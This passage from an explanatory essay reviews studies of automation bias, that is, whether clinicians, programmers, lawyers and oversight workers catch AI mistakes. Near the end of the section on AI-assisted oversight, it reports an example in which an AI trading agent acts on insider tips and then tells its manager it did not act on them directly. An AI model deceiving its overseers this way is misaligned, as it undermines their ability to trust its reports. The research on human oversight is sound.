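A smaller experiment with a commercial AI product avoids some of these problems. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst, on 20 brain scans. Three were residents with a year or less of experience in brain imaging, three were board-certified radiologists, and three were board-certified neuroradiologists, who specialise in the brain. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the AI software and once without.

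On ten of the scans, the software had marked something harmless as an aneurysm, most often a loop in a blood vessel. The three readers in each group together gave 30 ratings of these false marks.

| Readers | Rated "certainly not an aneurysm" without AI | The same rating with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Board-certified radiologists | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Neuroradiologists | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

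The false marks led the residents to recommend more follow-up MRI scans. They recommended one for 9 of these findings when reading alone and for 21 when reading with the software. The neuroradiologists recommended one for 8 findings when reading alone and for 6 with the software.

The residents also gained the most when the software was right. They found 69% of the real aneurysms alone and all of them with the software. The neuroradiologists had little room to improve and went from 94% to 97%.

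Expertise gave much better protection here than in the mammography experiment, possibly because the software's errors were easier to check. A mark on a scan shows a neuroradiologist where to look, and they can then recognise a harmless loop. A suggested BI-RADS category applies to a whole mammogram, so it doesn't direct the reader to a particular spot. However, Kim and colleagues measured the readers' bias only for false alarms, and an AI that overlooks something leaves no mark to inspect. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, dropped from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. The radiologists also spent less time looking at the cancers in those cases.

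Each group had only three readers, so one unusually careful or careless person could have changed the result. Even an expert who recognises a false alarm may not act on that judgement. Two of the nine radiologists said they would follow up on AI findings they doubted because they feared legal consequences.

### Mixed results across medicine

Results from other medical studies are mixed on whether experts follow AI less often than non-experts. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, 34 of which looked at expertise. Ten of those examined how expertise affected clinicians' use of the AI's recommendations. In five, experts followed the AI less often than non-experts, and in the other five there was no clear relationship.

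The findings on accuracy are mixed too. Nine studies found that AI assistance improved the performance of experts and non-experts to a similar degree, six found that non-experts gained more, and two found that experts gained more.

Few of these results show who catches errors, because an expert who follows an AI less may be rejecting its mistakes, its correct answers or both. Only two of the studies reported that experts were less likely than non-experts to follow wrong advice. A finding of "no clear relationship" is weak evidence that expertise makes no difference, because a study with few experts can easily miss a real effect.

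Jackson and colleagues left out studies with fewer than 30 participants, which rules out both the mammography and aneurysm experiments. The rule is sensible when the question is how different kinds of people behave, because nine radiologists are a small sample of people even if they produce hundreds of ratings.

The reviewed studies also defined expertise differently. Most used years of experience or level of training, but with different cutoffs. Some compared medical students with residents, and others compared general physicians with subspecialists, so the "non-experts" in one study could have been the "experts" in another.

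### Years of experience and skill on the task

*Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support* (Kücking, Hübner and colleagues, 2024) compares career stage with tested skill in wound care. The participants, 133 nurses and 77 physicians in Germany, looked at photographs of chronic wounds and decided whether moisture had softened the skin at the edge, a complication called maceration. They judged six photographs alone and then six with an AI recommendation. Half of the recommendations were wrong, and nobody had warned them that this could happen.

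Participants with a certificate in wound care agreed with 29% of the wrong recommendations, and those without one agreed with 46%, counting an answer of "not sure" as half an agreement. People who had done well on the first six photographs also agreed with fewer wrong recommendations. In a statistical model that included both traits, the rate of agreement with wrong recommendations was about 12 percentage points lower for someone who had judged all six photographs correctly than for someone who had judged three correctly, and about 13 points lower for someone with a certificate than for someone without one.

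Age made no difference to whether clinicians resisted wrong advice. Older clinicians have usually worked for longer, so if time in the profession were enough to protect people, age should have had at least a weak effect. A nurse can work for 20 years on wards where macerated wounds are rare, or see many of them without ever learning which judgements were wrong.

Kücking and colleagues concluded that non-specialists have the most to gain from AI support but are also the most likely to follow it when it is wrong. The residents in the aneurysm experiment fit that description well.

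Longer work experience was, however, associated with more correct decisions in *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1,338 decisions by 223 physicians and nurses on the same kind of task. The association held even after the researchers allowed for each person's unaided performance. The unaided test may have been too short to measure skill precisely, in which case years of experience could reflect skill that the test missed.

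The 2026 analysis also compared the influence of these traits with the AI's, using odds ratios, which multiply the odds of a correct decision. The last column below shows what each ratio would mean for a clinician who otherwise had a 40% chance of being right.

| Factor | Odds ratio | A 40% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct AI recommendation, compared with a wrong one | 10.0 | 87% |
| High unaided performance | 2.44 | 62% |
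| Longer work experience | 1.89 | 56% |
| Relevant formal qualification | 1.40 | 48% |

Whether the AI was right affected clinicians' accuracy far more than their skill or experience did. The ratios for skill and experience are harder to compare with each other, because each depends on how large a difference in skill or experience it describes. They also combine decisions made with right and wrong recommendations, so they show that skilled and experienced clinicians were more accurate overall, but not that they caught more of the AI's mistakes.

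Even a careful measure of years of experience depends on which field is counted. The three board-certified radiologists in the aneurysm experiment had worked in radiology for five to six and a half years, but in neuroradiology for only two to three. They were well-established radiologists who were fairly new to this task. A hospital that wants to know who will catch AI errors on brain scans would learn more by testing its staff on brain scans than by reading their CVs.

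### Programmers and AI-written code

In software development, too, seniority does not guarantee relevant knowledge. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) reports an experiment in which programmers fixed faulty programs with or without a large language model. Less experienced programmers who had the model solved far more problems than those who did not, but among programmers with at least five years of experience, those without the model did somewhat better.

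Programmers who knew Eiffel, the language used in the experiment, well seemed by contrast to benefit the most from the model, although the results varied too much for a firm conclusion. The researchers conjecture that long practice at correcting Eiffel code had taught these programmers to tell good suggestions from bad ones. That would fit the results from wound care, where specific training helped and age did not. But this comparison shows how many problems each group solved, not how many of the model's wrong suggestions they caught. A better model could also turn the experienced programmers' loss into a gain without any change in their skill.

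In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of developers working with AI coding assistants, a developer with about a year and a half of professional experience caught a critical authorisation flaw that more senior participants missed. Such flaws can let users do things they have no permission to do. The researchers credit the developer's specific security knowledge and deliberate checking habits, and other participants also named security knowledge as the main factor in whether AI-written code is secure. This is only one anecdote, but it illustrates how seniority can be a poor guide to who will catch an error.

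Professional programmers as a group can be poor at spotting AI mistakes. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 86 Python programmers judged assertions written by a language model. Assertions are statements in a program that specify what should be true at that point, such as that a list is never empty. The programmers caught 49% of the incorrect assertions and wrongly rejected 26% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. They were about equally confident when judging correct and incorrect assertions, so they could not have used their confidence to decide which ones to recheck.

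Experience may also help programmers by making them check more. In a survey reported in *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), more experienced people said they checked AI-generated code more often and more consistently. Less experienced people were more likely to ask the AI to try again when something went wrong and to find code confusing. The researchers attributed these differences more to accumulated practice with coding and AI tools than to being a professional.

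People who check more often don't necessarily check better. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reports a survey of researchers who write programs for their work. Their methods of checking AI-generated code varied little with programming experience, and more than half reported running the code. Running a program exposes crashes, but a program that runs without crashing can still calculate the wrong thing. Confidence did change with experience. Newer programmers were more confident in the AI than in themselves, and this reversed at roughly four years of experience.

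### Experts start with more right answers

Studies may conflict partly because researchers measure susceptibility to bad advice in different ways. Experts get more cases right on their own, which raises some common measures and lowers others.

Suppose a specialist and a trainee each judge 100 scans as healthy or diseased, and the AI is wrong about every one. Without the AI, the specialist would get 80 right and the trainee 60. After seeing the AI's answers, each abandons a quarter of their correct judgements and keeps all the incorrect ones.

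| | Specialist | Trainee |
|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 80 | 60 |
| Right after wrong advice | 60 | 45 |
| Fall in accuracy | 20 points | 15 points |
| Agreement with wrong advice | 40% | 55% |
| Relative self-reliance | 75% | 75% |

Experts and non-experts were equally easy to sway, as measured by relative self-reliance, the share of initially correct answers that people keep when the AI is wrong. Other measures give conflicting impressions. Experts agreed with wrong advice less often, which suggests that expertise protects people, but their accuracy fell further, which suggests that wrong advice harms experts more.

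The 15-point difference in agreement in this example is almost as large as the 17-point difference between clinicians with and without a wound-care certificate. Some of the certificate holders' advantage may therefore have come from already knowing the answer rather than from resisting the AI's advice. Probably not all of it did, because the certificate still mattered after the researchers adjusted for how well clinicians did without the AI, though six photographs give only a rough measure of a clinician's skill.

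The aneurysm experiment is better evidence that experts are harder to sway. Of the residents and neuroradiologists, only the residents changed their minds. Both groups gave the same number of confident "no aneurysm" ratings when they worked alone, so a difference in starting accuracy on these findings cannot explain the result.

The two groups may have given the same rating for different reasons. The residents missed nearly a third of the real aneurysms when they read alone, so they may also have missed some of the harmless vessel loops. They would then have been seeing those loops for the first time when the software marked them. A neuroradiologist is more likely to have already recognised the loop, and so to have had a reason to disagree with the software. Kim and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it matches learners' tendency to question an AI only when its answer clashed with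 something they already believed.

But experts do sometimes give up correct answers. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) recorded the first and final answers of 28 people who work in pathology, most of them with more than 15 years of experience. Participants estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells, first alone and then, two weeks later, with estimates from a real AI model. Direct DNA sequencing of a tumour requires a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true percentage.

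Participants followed the AI from a right answer to a wrong one in 38 of the 560 assessments made with AI (about 7%), and from a wrong answer to a right one in 29. By this count the AI did slightly more harm than good. Yet the estimates became more accurate on average. Without a time limit, participants' typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. Many estimates must have moved closer to the truth without crossing the 25% line.

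The 7% figure may understate how easily the AI misled the experts, because it is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right or the participant was wrong from the start. If the participant was initially right and the AI wrong in 100 cases, for example, 38 reversals would mean a relative self-reliance of only 62%.

However, some of the 38 reversals may have had little to do with the AI. Pathologists often disagree about tumour cell percentages, and the same person may give a different estimate two weeks later. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how often pathologists change their own estimates.

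### Experts can reject good advice too

Relying less on AI can make people less accurate when the AI is right. In the pathology experiment, Rosbach and colleagues measured how far participants moved towards the AI's estimate, on a scale from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it. The average was 0.51, but participants with more than 15 years of experience scored about 0.18 lower than those with fewer than five, after the researchers adjusted for how confident people felt. Only two participants were in the least experienced group, so this figure comes mostly from comparing people who were already well established. Like the weight of advice, the scale doesn't measure whether the advice was good. But the AI improved estimates on average, so participants who moved less may have missed some of the benefit.

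A study of autism diagnosis found signs of the same problem. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, gave 21 clinicians the notes on four real children and asked whether they would refer each child for an autism evaluation. For two of the children, an AI tool underlined behaviours that matched the diagnostic criteria and suggested a conclusion. The clinicians were right in 66.7% of cases without AI, 62.5% when the AI's suggestion was correct and 40.0% when it was wrong.

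| | Trainees | Clinicians who had completed their training |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 13 of 20 (65%) | 15 of 22 (68%) |
| Correct suggestion | 11 of 16 (69%) | 9 of 16 (56%) |
| Wrong suggestion | 0 of 4 (0%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |

The trainees never overcame a wrong suggestion. The trained clinicians usually did, but they performed worse than the trainees when the suggestion was correct. Leroy and colleagues interpret this as scepticism that is productive but can become excessive. The trained clinicians may have been more willing to reject the AI's suggestions in general, as well as better at spotting its errors.

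The numbers are too small to support much more than a suspicion. Someone guessing between two answers would have a one in 16 chance of being wrong four times in a row. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant by the usual test, but that test treated every decision as independent, and each clinician made two.

The wrong suggestions also came from only two cases. In one, the researchers had accidentally left in a sentence stating that the child had autism, while the AI tool suggested that the child did not. When clinicians read this case without AI, three of the four trainees got it right and neither of the two trained clinicians did, the opposite of what one would expect if training improved accuracy.

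Larger studies suggest more strongly that clinicians reject good advice. Jackson and colleagues cite AI systems in real clinical use that did not change patients' outcomes because clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their first judgement. In four of the five studies in their review that examined how expertise affected attitudes to AI, experts trusted the AI less or found it less helpful than non-experts did.

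A randomised trial described by Sánchez shows how much good advice can go unused. Physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on a set of diagnostic reasoning cases, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%. Part of the gap may exist because some physicians didn't ask the model the right questions, rather than because they rejected its advice. But physicians with access would, on average, have scored much higher by copying the model's answers than they did by combining them with their own professional judgement.

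## Why do people accept wrong answers they could have rejected?

Physicians and pathologists sometimes give a right answer, see an AI's wrong one and switch. Lack of knowledge cannot explain the switch, because they had the right answer a moment earlier. It also probably doesn't explain why very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. To reject a wrong answer, people have to use what they know while looking at a finished answer, and experiments have found several ways they fail to do this.

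### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Chanda and colleagues recorded such switches among 46 physicians who worked in dermatology, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each one, they saw the answer from CORA, a system built on the language model Llama 4 Scout, and the guideline and textbook passages it cited. They then judged whether each passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer before keeping or changing their own.

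CORA raised the physicians' accuracy across 736 decisions from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one physician did worse with it. The physicians replaced 110 wrong answers with right ones and 23 right answers with wrong ones. They also showed some ability to tell good advice from bad. They kept their answer in 65% of the cases where they had been right and CORA was wrong, but failed to adopt CORA's answer in only 36% of the cases where they had been wrong and it was right.

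The results look very different once they are split by whether the physician thought that any of the cited passages supported CORA's answer.

| | CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | CORA right: physician switched to the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| No passage seemed to support CORA | 23 of 25 (92%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| At least one passage seemed to | 8 of 23 (35%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |

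Physicians followed CORA's answers far more often when a citation seemed to support them, whether the answers were right or wrong. In signal detection terms, apparent support raised the physicians' threshold for rejecting an answer.

The physicians had good reason to consider the citations. In the disagreements where a passage seemed to support CORA, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases, so deferring to it was usually correct. Even where no passage seemed to support it, CORA was right in 50 of 75 cases. The physicians' final answers were right in 40 of those 75, so they would have done better by copying CORA every time. Apparent support is a useful clue that an answer is right, but a physician who relies on it has little protection in the minority of cases where it misleads.

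A cited passage can mislead when it covers the right subject but doesn't settle the question. For example, a textbook may state that a drug treats a certain rash without showing that doctors should try that drug first. Chanda and colleagues argue that such a citation may be more dangerous than none, because it makes the answer look verifiable. The physicians in this experiment at least had to read and rate each passage, with the relevant sentences highlighted. In ordinary use, a busy reader may see only that a citation is there. *Plausibility as Failure* reports that people rating chatbot answers over three rounds relied more on fluency and plausible-looking citations as the tasks became denser.

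The dermatology result is based on 48 decisions, and the 95% confidence interval for the 35% figure is 17% to 53%. The difference between 92% and 35% is still too large for chance alone to explain, but the citations may not have caused it. Chanda and colleagues did not assign convincing and unconvincing citations at random. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already half persuaded by it may have read a passage more generously, despite instructions to judge support separately from correctness. Questions on which a textbook seems to support the wrong option may also be harder, and physicians who initially got them right may have been close to guessing.

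Other research that Chanda and colleagues cite comes closer to showing a causal effect. People reported more trust in AI answers with citations, even when the researchers had picked the citations at random. But the participants were not experts, and their reported trust may not match how a physician acts on a diagnosis.

### Doubting an answer and leaving it alone

People may also doubt an AI's answer and do nothing about it. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each one, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with false ones at least two points off. They kept only the 26 planted errors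 that a rater could verify from the video, so the raters could in principle have rejected every one.

On a five-point scale, the raters' agreement averaged 2.73 for the planted errors and 3.85 for the correct scores. Dong and colleagues summarise this difference with an AUC of 0.77, meaning that a randomly chosen rating of a planted error would be lower than a randomly chosen rating of a correct score about 77% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. If only clear disagreement counts as a catch, the raters caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct scores, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They caught large errors more often than small ones.

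Experts revised their own scores in only 21% of cases after seeing a planted error, compared with 17% after seeing a correct score. Dong and colleagues take this to suggest that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their ratings.

This is weaker evidence of inaction than it seems, because each rater had already scored the video. A rater who disagreed with a false AI score usually had nothing to fix and was right to keep the original score. Some of the revisions raters made after seeing a planted error moved their scores towards it, which was worse than leaving them unchanged. To find out whether people act on their doubts, researchers would need a task in which the AI's answer stands unless someone overrules it.

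*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a study of people overseeing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The agents' work contained a planted defect that caused no visible failure. In one task, for instance, the defect was in the rules for refunds. The researchers traced how far the participants got in 71 attempts.

| Stage the participant reached | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Began the task | 71 |
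| Examined a risk connected with the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

In 36 of the study's 45 unsuccessful or partly successful checks, the participant never found the evidence of the defect. In five others, the participant had the evidence but did not see what it meant, and in the remaining four, the participant recognised the defect but did not correct it. Most of those who never found the evidence had done some checking but had looked in the wrong place. Across the study, participants did some further checking in about 92% of first-round attempts and about as often in the second round.

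### Giving up "I don't know"

A person who does not know the answer to a question can avoid a mistake by not answering. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that people almost stop doing this when AI advice is available. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that people rarely write about so that the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always make up a wrong answer. Participants could leave any question blank or write that they did not know.

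In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people who could ask the AI for advice declined 6% of the time. The live AI had sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers saved in advance. This time the figures were 44% and 3%.

People with access to AI also got fewer questions right. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, the share of right answers was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it. Yet people with AI were more confident in the one experiment that measured confidence, where unpaid participants averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

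The fall in right answers matters more for error detection than the fall in "I don't know" answers. If people had used the AI only to fill gaps in their knowledge, they would have given wrong answers where they would otherwise have said "I don't know", but kept the right answers they could have given anyway. Marcoccia and colleagues assigned people to the groups at random, so both groups should have known the films about equally well. People with the AI therefore seem to have missed about two thirds of the right answers they would have given by themselves. Some of those would have been lucky guesses, but the people who guessed them still did better than those who took the AI's advice.

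The researchers then tested whether money would make people more careful. In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining. The payments made no detectable difference to how often people declined when the researchers explained the rule only once, at the start. In the last two experiments, they repeated the rule at every question. Participants had to ask for the AI's advice in one of these, and saw it automatically in the other.

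| | Declined (advice on request) | Right (advice on request) | Declined (automatic advice) | Right (automatic advice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 35% | 27% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 39% | 27% |
| AI, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 1% | 7% |
| AI, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 7% | 14% |

People with AI advice were somewhat more accurate and more willing to decline when money was at stake, but they still did far worse than people without AI. When they had to ask for the advice, they did so on an average of 4.5 of the six questions with money at stake and 5.3 without. This suggests that they improved partly by consulting the AI less. But they also improved when they could not avoid seeing the advice, so they must have overruled it more often too.

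Under the payment rule, participants could avoid any loss by leaving every question blank. When they could request AI advice and had money at stake, they still gave wrong answers to about 76% of the questions. That works out to an average loss of 36 cents over six questions, compared with about 3 cents for those without AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI advice changes people's willingness to use their own judgement, not their ability to, because a small payment restored some of that willingness. They also argue that the drop in "I don't know" answers cannot be explained as sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But participants could not have known that in advance. The researchers put the same questions to stronger models, including GPT-5.5, which all failed the hardest question but were often right on the others. Someone used to such models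 would have had good reason to expect a useful answer.

The experiments therefore show that people rarely say "I don't know" when an AI's answer is available. They show less clearly that people were careless. It is unclear whether people would give up "I don't know" as readily if the advice were usually right. If they did, it would usually do no harm, but they would be just as vulnerable when the advice was wrong.

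### Help that spreads the AI's own mistakes

One way to make checking AI output easier is to give the human checkers an AI assistant, but the assistant may lead them to accept the mistakes they are there to catch. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online workers on 3,957 questions, most of them related to overseeing AI. The workers decided, for example, whether a household robot should refuse a task or whether an AI's message was deceptive.

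Some workers answered without help, and others had one of two kinds of help. In the first, the language model Claude Sonnet listed up to three candidate answers in random order, with a short reason for each and no preference indicated. In the second, Google's Gemini divided the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about, leaving the rest to the worker. Three workers answered each question under each condition, and the researchers treated the most common answer as a committee's decision.

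The candidate answers barely changed overall accuracy, which was 62.5% without help and 61.7% with it, because two opposite effects nearly cancelled out. Help from Sonnet raised the committees' accuracy by 7.3 percentage points on questions that Sonnet got right, but lowered it from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions that Sonnet got wrong. The pattern was much the same with Gemini's help, which lowered accuracy from 36.2% to 21.8% on questions that Gemini got wrong.

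Human committees working without help correctly answered 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet had got wrong, but only 20.6% when Sonnet helped them. These percentages do not measure how often people rejected wrong advice, because Sonnet made the errors when it answered the questions separately, as a benchmark, and its advice to the workers did not necessarily contain them. For some sets of factual questions, Sonnet could search the web when it answered alone but not when it assisted the workers, so its two answers could differ.

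This is a serious loss if humans are meant to check AI, because a second opinion is most valuable when the first is wrong. The household robot tasks show what this could mean in practice. The committees refused 89.7% of the unsafe tasks in one set without help, but 81.2% or 84.9% with help, depending on the kind of assistance. With help, they also became more willing to approve the safe tasks.

Having the right answer on the screen did little to help people reject a wrong one. In two sets of questions with only two possible answers each, Shi and colleagues looked at cases where Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong and the other was right. Workers who picked one of the candidates chose the right one 11% of the time in one set and 16% in the other, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Part of the problem was the questions themselves. Committees without help were right on only about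 28% and 36% of the test questions in these sets that Sonnet got wrong, which suggests that the questions were misleading for both people and the model. Sonnet's reasons for the wrong candidate seem to have lowered accuracy further.

In one case, an AI trading agent bought shares after repeated insider tips, then told its manager that it had considered the tips but had not acted on them directly. The answer key listed this message as not deceptive because it disclosed the tips, though a reader could well dispute that. All three workers without help agreed with the key, with an average confidence of 67%. The three workers with help saw both possible answers, each with a reason, and all chose "deceptive", with an average confidence of only 42%. According to Shi and colleagues, these workers had doubts but deferred anyway.

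Gemini's smaller questions could also steer people. In one task, workers had to predict which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. Gemini filled in answers to the questions of which reply was more empathetic and which was better overall, and its answers pointed to the wrong reply. All three workers with this help chose that reply, while all three without it chose correctly. The workers with help took longer, 57 to 347 seconds compared with 27 to 80, but still missed the error. They may have felt they were working through the problem when they were mostly reading Gemini's reasoning.

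Shi and colleagues picked both examples to illustrate how help can go wrong, and the wider comparison also has a weakness. They recruited workers for each condition separately and have no record of assigning them at random, so the groups may have differed in ability, effort or how often they looked things up. On one set of factual questions designed to require web searches, committees without help were right about 80% of the time, while those who saw Sonnet's candidates were right 53% of the time. One possible explanation is that workers searched the web when they had no candidate answers and stopped searching when they were shown some, but the researchers do not know who used the internet.

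The AI's help may also have made errors harder to catch because the online workers, unlike the schoolchildren in Hatfield, saw its candidate answers before committing to one. Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement first, and they point to earlier work in which people relied on AI more appropriately when it gave them search results and evidence without its verdict. CORA gave the physicians both the evidence and a verdict, so they already knew which answer the evidence was meant to support when they weighed it.

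### Five false citations in an Alabama court

Lawyers can easily check whether a cited case exists by looking it up in a legal database such as Westlaw. Yet in May 2025, lawyers at the American firm Butler Snow filed two motions containing five false citations from ChatGPT. The sanctions order in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, gives an unusually detailed account of how this happened.

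The law firm Butler Snow was defending a former head of Alabama's prison system against a lawsuit by a prisoner. In a minor dispute over when the firm's lawyers could question the prisoner under oath, a partner added citations from ChatGPT to motions that a colleague had drafted. One citation named a real case, but that case concerned a criminal sentence and was irrelevant to the point at issue. Another included a database number that led to a case about an injury at sea. Anyone who opened these cases would have seen that the citations were wrong.

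The partner was experienced in law and had some experience with AI. He was an assistant leader of the firm's civil rights litigation group and had made limited use of AI products since about March 2024. He told the court that he knew of the firm's restrictions on AI and had not complied with them. According to Bloomberg Law's *Butler Snow Attorneys Disqualified Over Fake AI Case Citations* (2025), the judge cited the firm's repeated internal warnings about the risks of AI as a reason for imposing more than a fine and a reprimand.

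His legal knowledge may have made the citations look more believable. ABA Journal's *AI-hallucinated cases end up in more court filings* reports that he was looking for cases to support a legal position he thought was well established. The invented cases matched what he believed about the law, so they gave him no reason for suspicion. People who know a subject are better able to catch false statements about it, but they can still miss a made-up source for a true statement.

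The colleague who signed and filed the motions could also have caught the mistakes, but he read the partner's additions for grammar and typing errors and did not look up the cases. He told the court that he did not usually check citations his supervisors had added, and that he had not known these came from ChatGPT. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama publicly reprimanded both men and a third lawyer, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar.

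One case cannot show how often lawyers skip this check, but large firms with rules on AI have continued to make similar mistakes. Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* reports that the Wall Street firm apologised to a bankruptcy judge in April 2026 for AI-generated errors in a motion, while pointing to its comprehensive policies and training requirements. In both cases the opposing side found the errors. Its lawyers had no special knowledge that the lawyers filing the motions lacked, but they had a strong reason to look up the citations.

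## Does knowing how AI works help people catch its mistakes?

The Butler Snow partner was generally familiar with AI but still added ChatGPT's false citations to a motion. More specific knowledge might have prevented this, because a lawyer who knows that chatbots tend to invent case citations knows to check them first.

### What AI knowledge can and cannot supply

Knowing where errors are likely can help even a reader who knows nothing about the subject. Suppose a chatbot writes a report with 100 statements, 20 of which are citations. Half of the citations and four of the other 80 statements are wrong. A reader who flags every citation and nothing else catches 10 of the 14 errors (71%) and wrongly flags 10 of the 86 correct statements (12%), for a d′ of about 1.8. A reader who flags 20 statements at random catches about three errors and has a d′ of about 0.

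The first reader does well without being able to tell a real citation from an invented one, but only while chatbots keep inventing citations. If a newer chatbot gets its citations right, doubting them produces mostly false alarms. Knowledge of anatomy or contract law goes out of date more slowly.

People who understand language models also have less reason to trust a confident tone. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that these models rarely express uncertainty, even when they lack the information to answer, so a confident reply is little evidence that it is correct.

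AI knowledge should also affect how people check AI answers. A chatbot that gives the same answer twice may be repeating the same mistake, and a second AI system can share the errors of the first. But a technical education does not guarantee that people will avoid relying on such checks. Some final-year computer engineering students told Shoufan and Esmaeil that they checked an answer by going back to the same model.

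Knowing how AI works can prompt a reader to open a cited case or redo a calculation, but it doesn't give them the right answer. They still need to know enough about the subject to judge what they find.

### Scientists and a developer label the same errors

Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, combined subject knowledge with knowledge of language models. Two experienced scientists wrote 68 questions about their own research papers, which covered noise from air flows and ways to test materials without damaging them. A system built on the open language model Mixtral answered the questions from the text of the papers. The scientists commented on every answer. They and a developer who specialises in language models then gave the problems short labels, such as "lacks detail".

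The developer and the two scientists produced 49 different labels. Of these, 20 were used by both the developer and the scientists, 14 by the developer alone, and 15 by the scientists alone. The developer paid more attention to how well the system extracted information and handled different formats, while the scientists cared more about scholarly quality and whether an answer would mislead a reader.

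One answer described how engineers tested an array of microphones before putting it into use. The developer labelled the answer as lacking detail and missing crucial information. The scientist who knew the project also labelled it incomplete, but added that it had a problem with chronology. It left out the main test, which came first and taught the engineers most of what they learned.

The developer was labelling problems that the scientists had already described in their comments, so these counts do not show that the developer found 14 kinds of error the scientists had overlooked. A few labels, such as "accurate" and "no issues", did not describe errors. With one developer and two scientists, some of the differences may also reflect personal wording habits. The exercise suggests that people with different knowledge describe the same failure differently, and that the person who knows the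 subject can be more precise about what went wrong.

In the next stage of the research, ten other scientists each read answers to 12 questions about three of their own papers. They first commented freely, then went through a checklist of 34 questions about known kinds of error. Without the checklist, all ten noticed that the system had misinterpreted something in a paper, but only one noticed made-up citation details, such as false author names or page numbers. According to the table of results, eight noticed them with the checklist, although the text names only five.

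Long experience in a field does not help much in spotting made-up page numbers, because few people know the real ones. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the scientists did not know that language models often invent citation details, and that checking them was a burden in a session with limited time. Seven of the ten scientists already used language models for research or general questions, but they had not learned from this to check citation details.

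Readers needed only one kind of knowledge to catch some of the errors. The system expanded "BVI noise" as "Boundary Value Problem" noise, but BVI stands for "Blade Vortex Interaction", a source of helicopter noise. A reader has to know the field or look up the term to catch that. The system also cited page 13 of a 10-page article, an error that anyone who thought to open the article could catch.

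The checklist gave the scientists a piece of AI knowledge when they needed it, and they became much better at catching exactly the errors that subject knowledge did not cover. But they always used the checklist on a second look at the answers, so the second look may explain some of the gain. A prompt to inspect the citations also helps more than general knowledge of AI would. Randomised trials of training could test whether people can learn such things in advance and remember to use them.

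### Nine countries and an aircraft identification task

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested whether a little knowledge of AI makes people rely on it more. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. The samples were representative of all adults, except in China and Russia, where they represented urban adults.

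Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used a set of visual features to decide whether each one belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They had five practice rounds with feedback. In the next ten rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer, and part or all of a feature was hidden. They then usually received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The survey described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn decided at random whether the advice was right.

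To measure what people brought with them, the researchers built an index of AI background that runs from 0 to 1 and has three parts:

- Knowledge, measured by two quiz questions about AI, made up one fifth of the index.
- Familiarity, meaning how far people had heard or read about AI, made up two fifths.
- Experience, which covered programming and the use of applications that people recognised as AI, made up the other two fifths.

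Knowledge counted for less because the quiz was so hard. Only 25 of 9,016 people got both questions completely right. The average score on the whole index was 0.23.

The table gives the estimated chance that a person changed their answer after advice from the AI.

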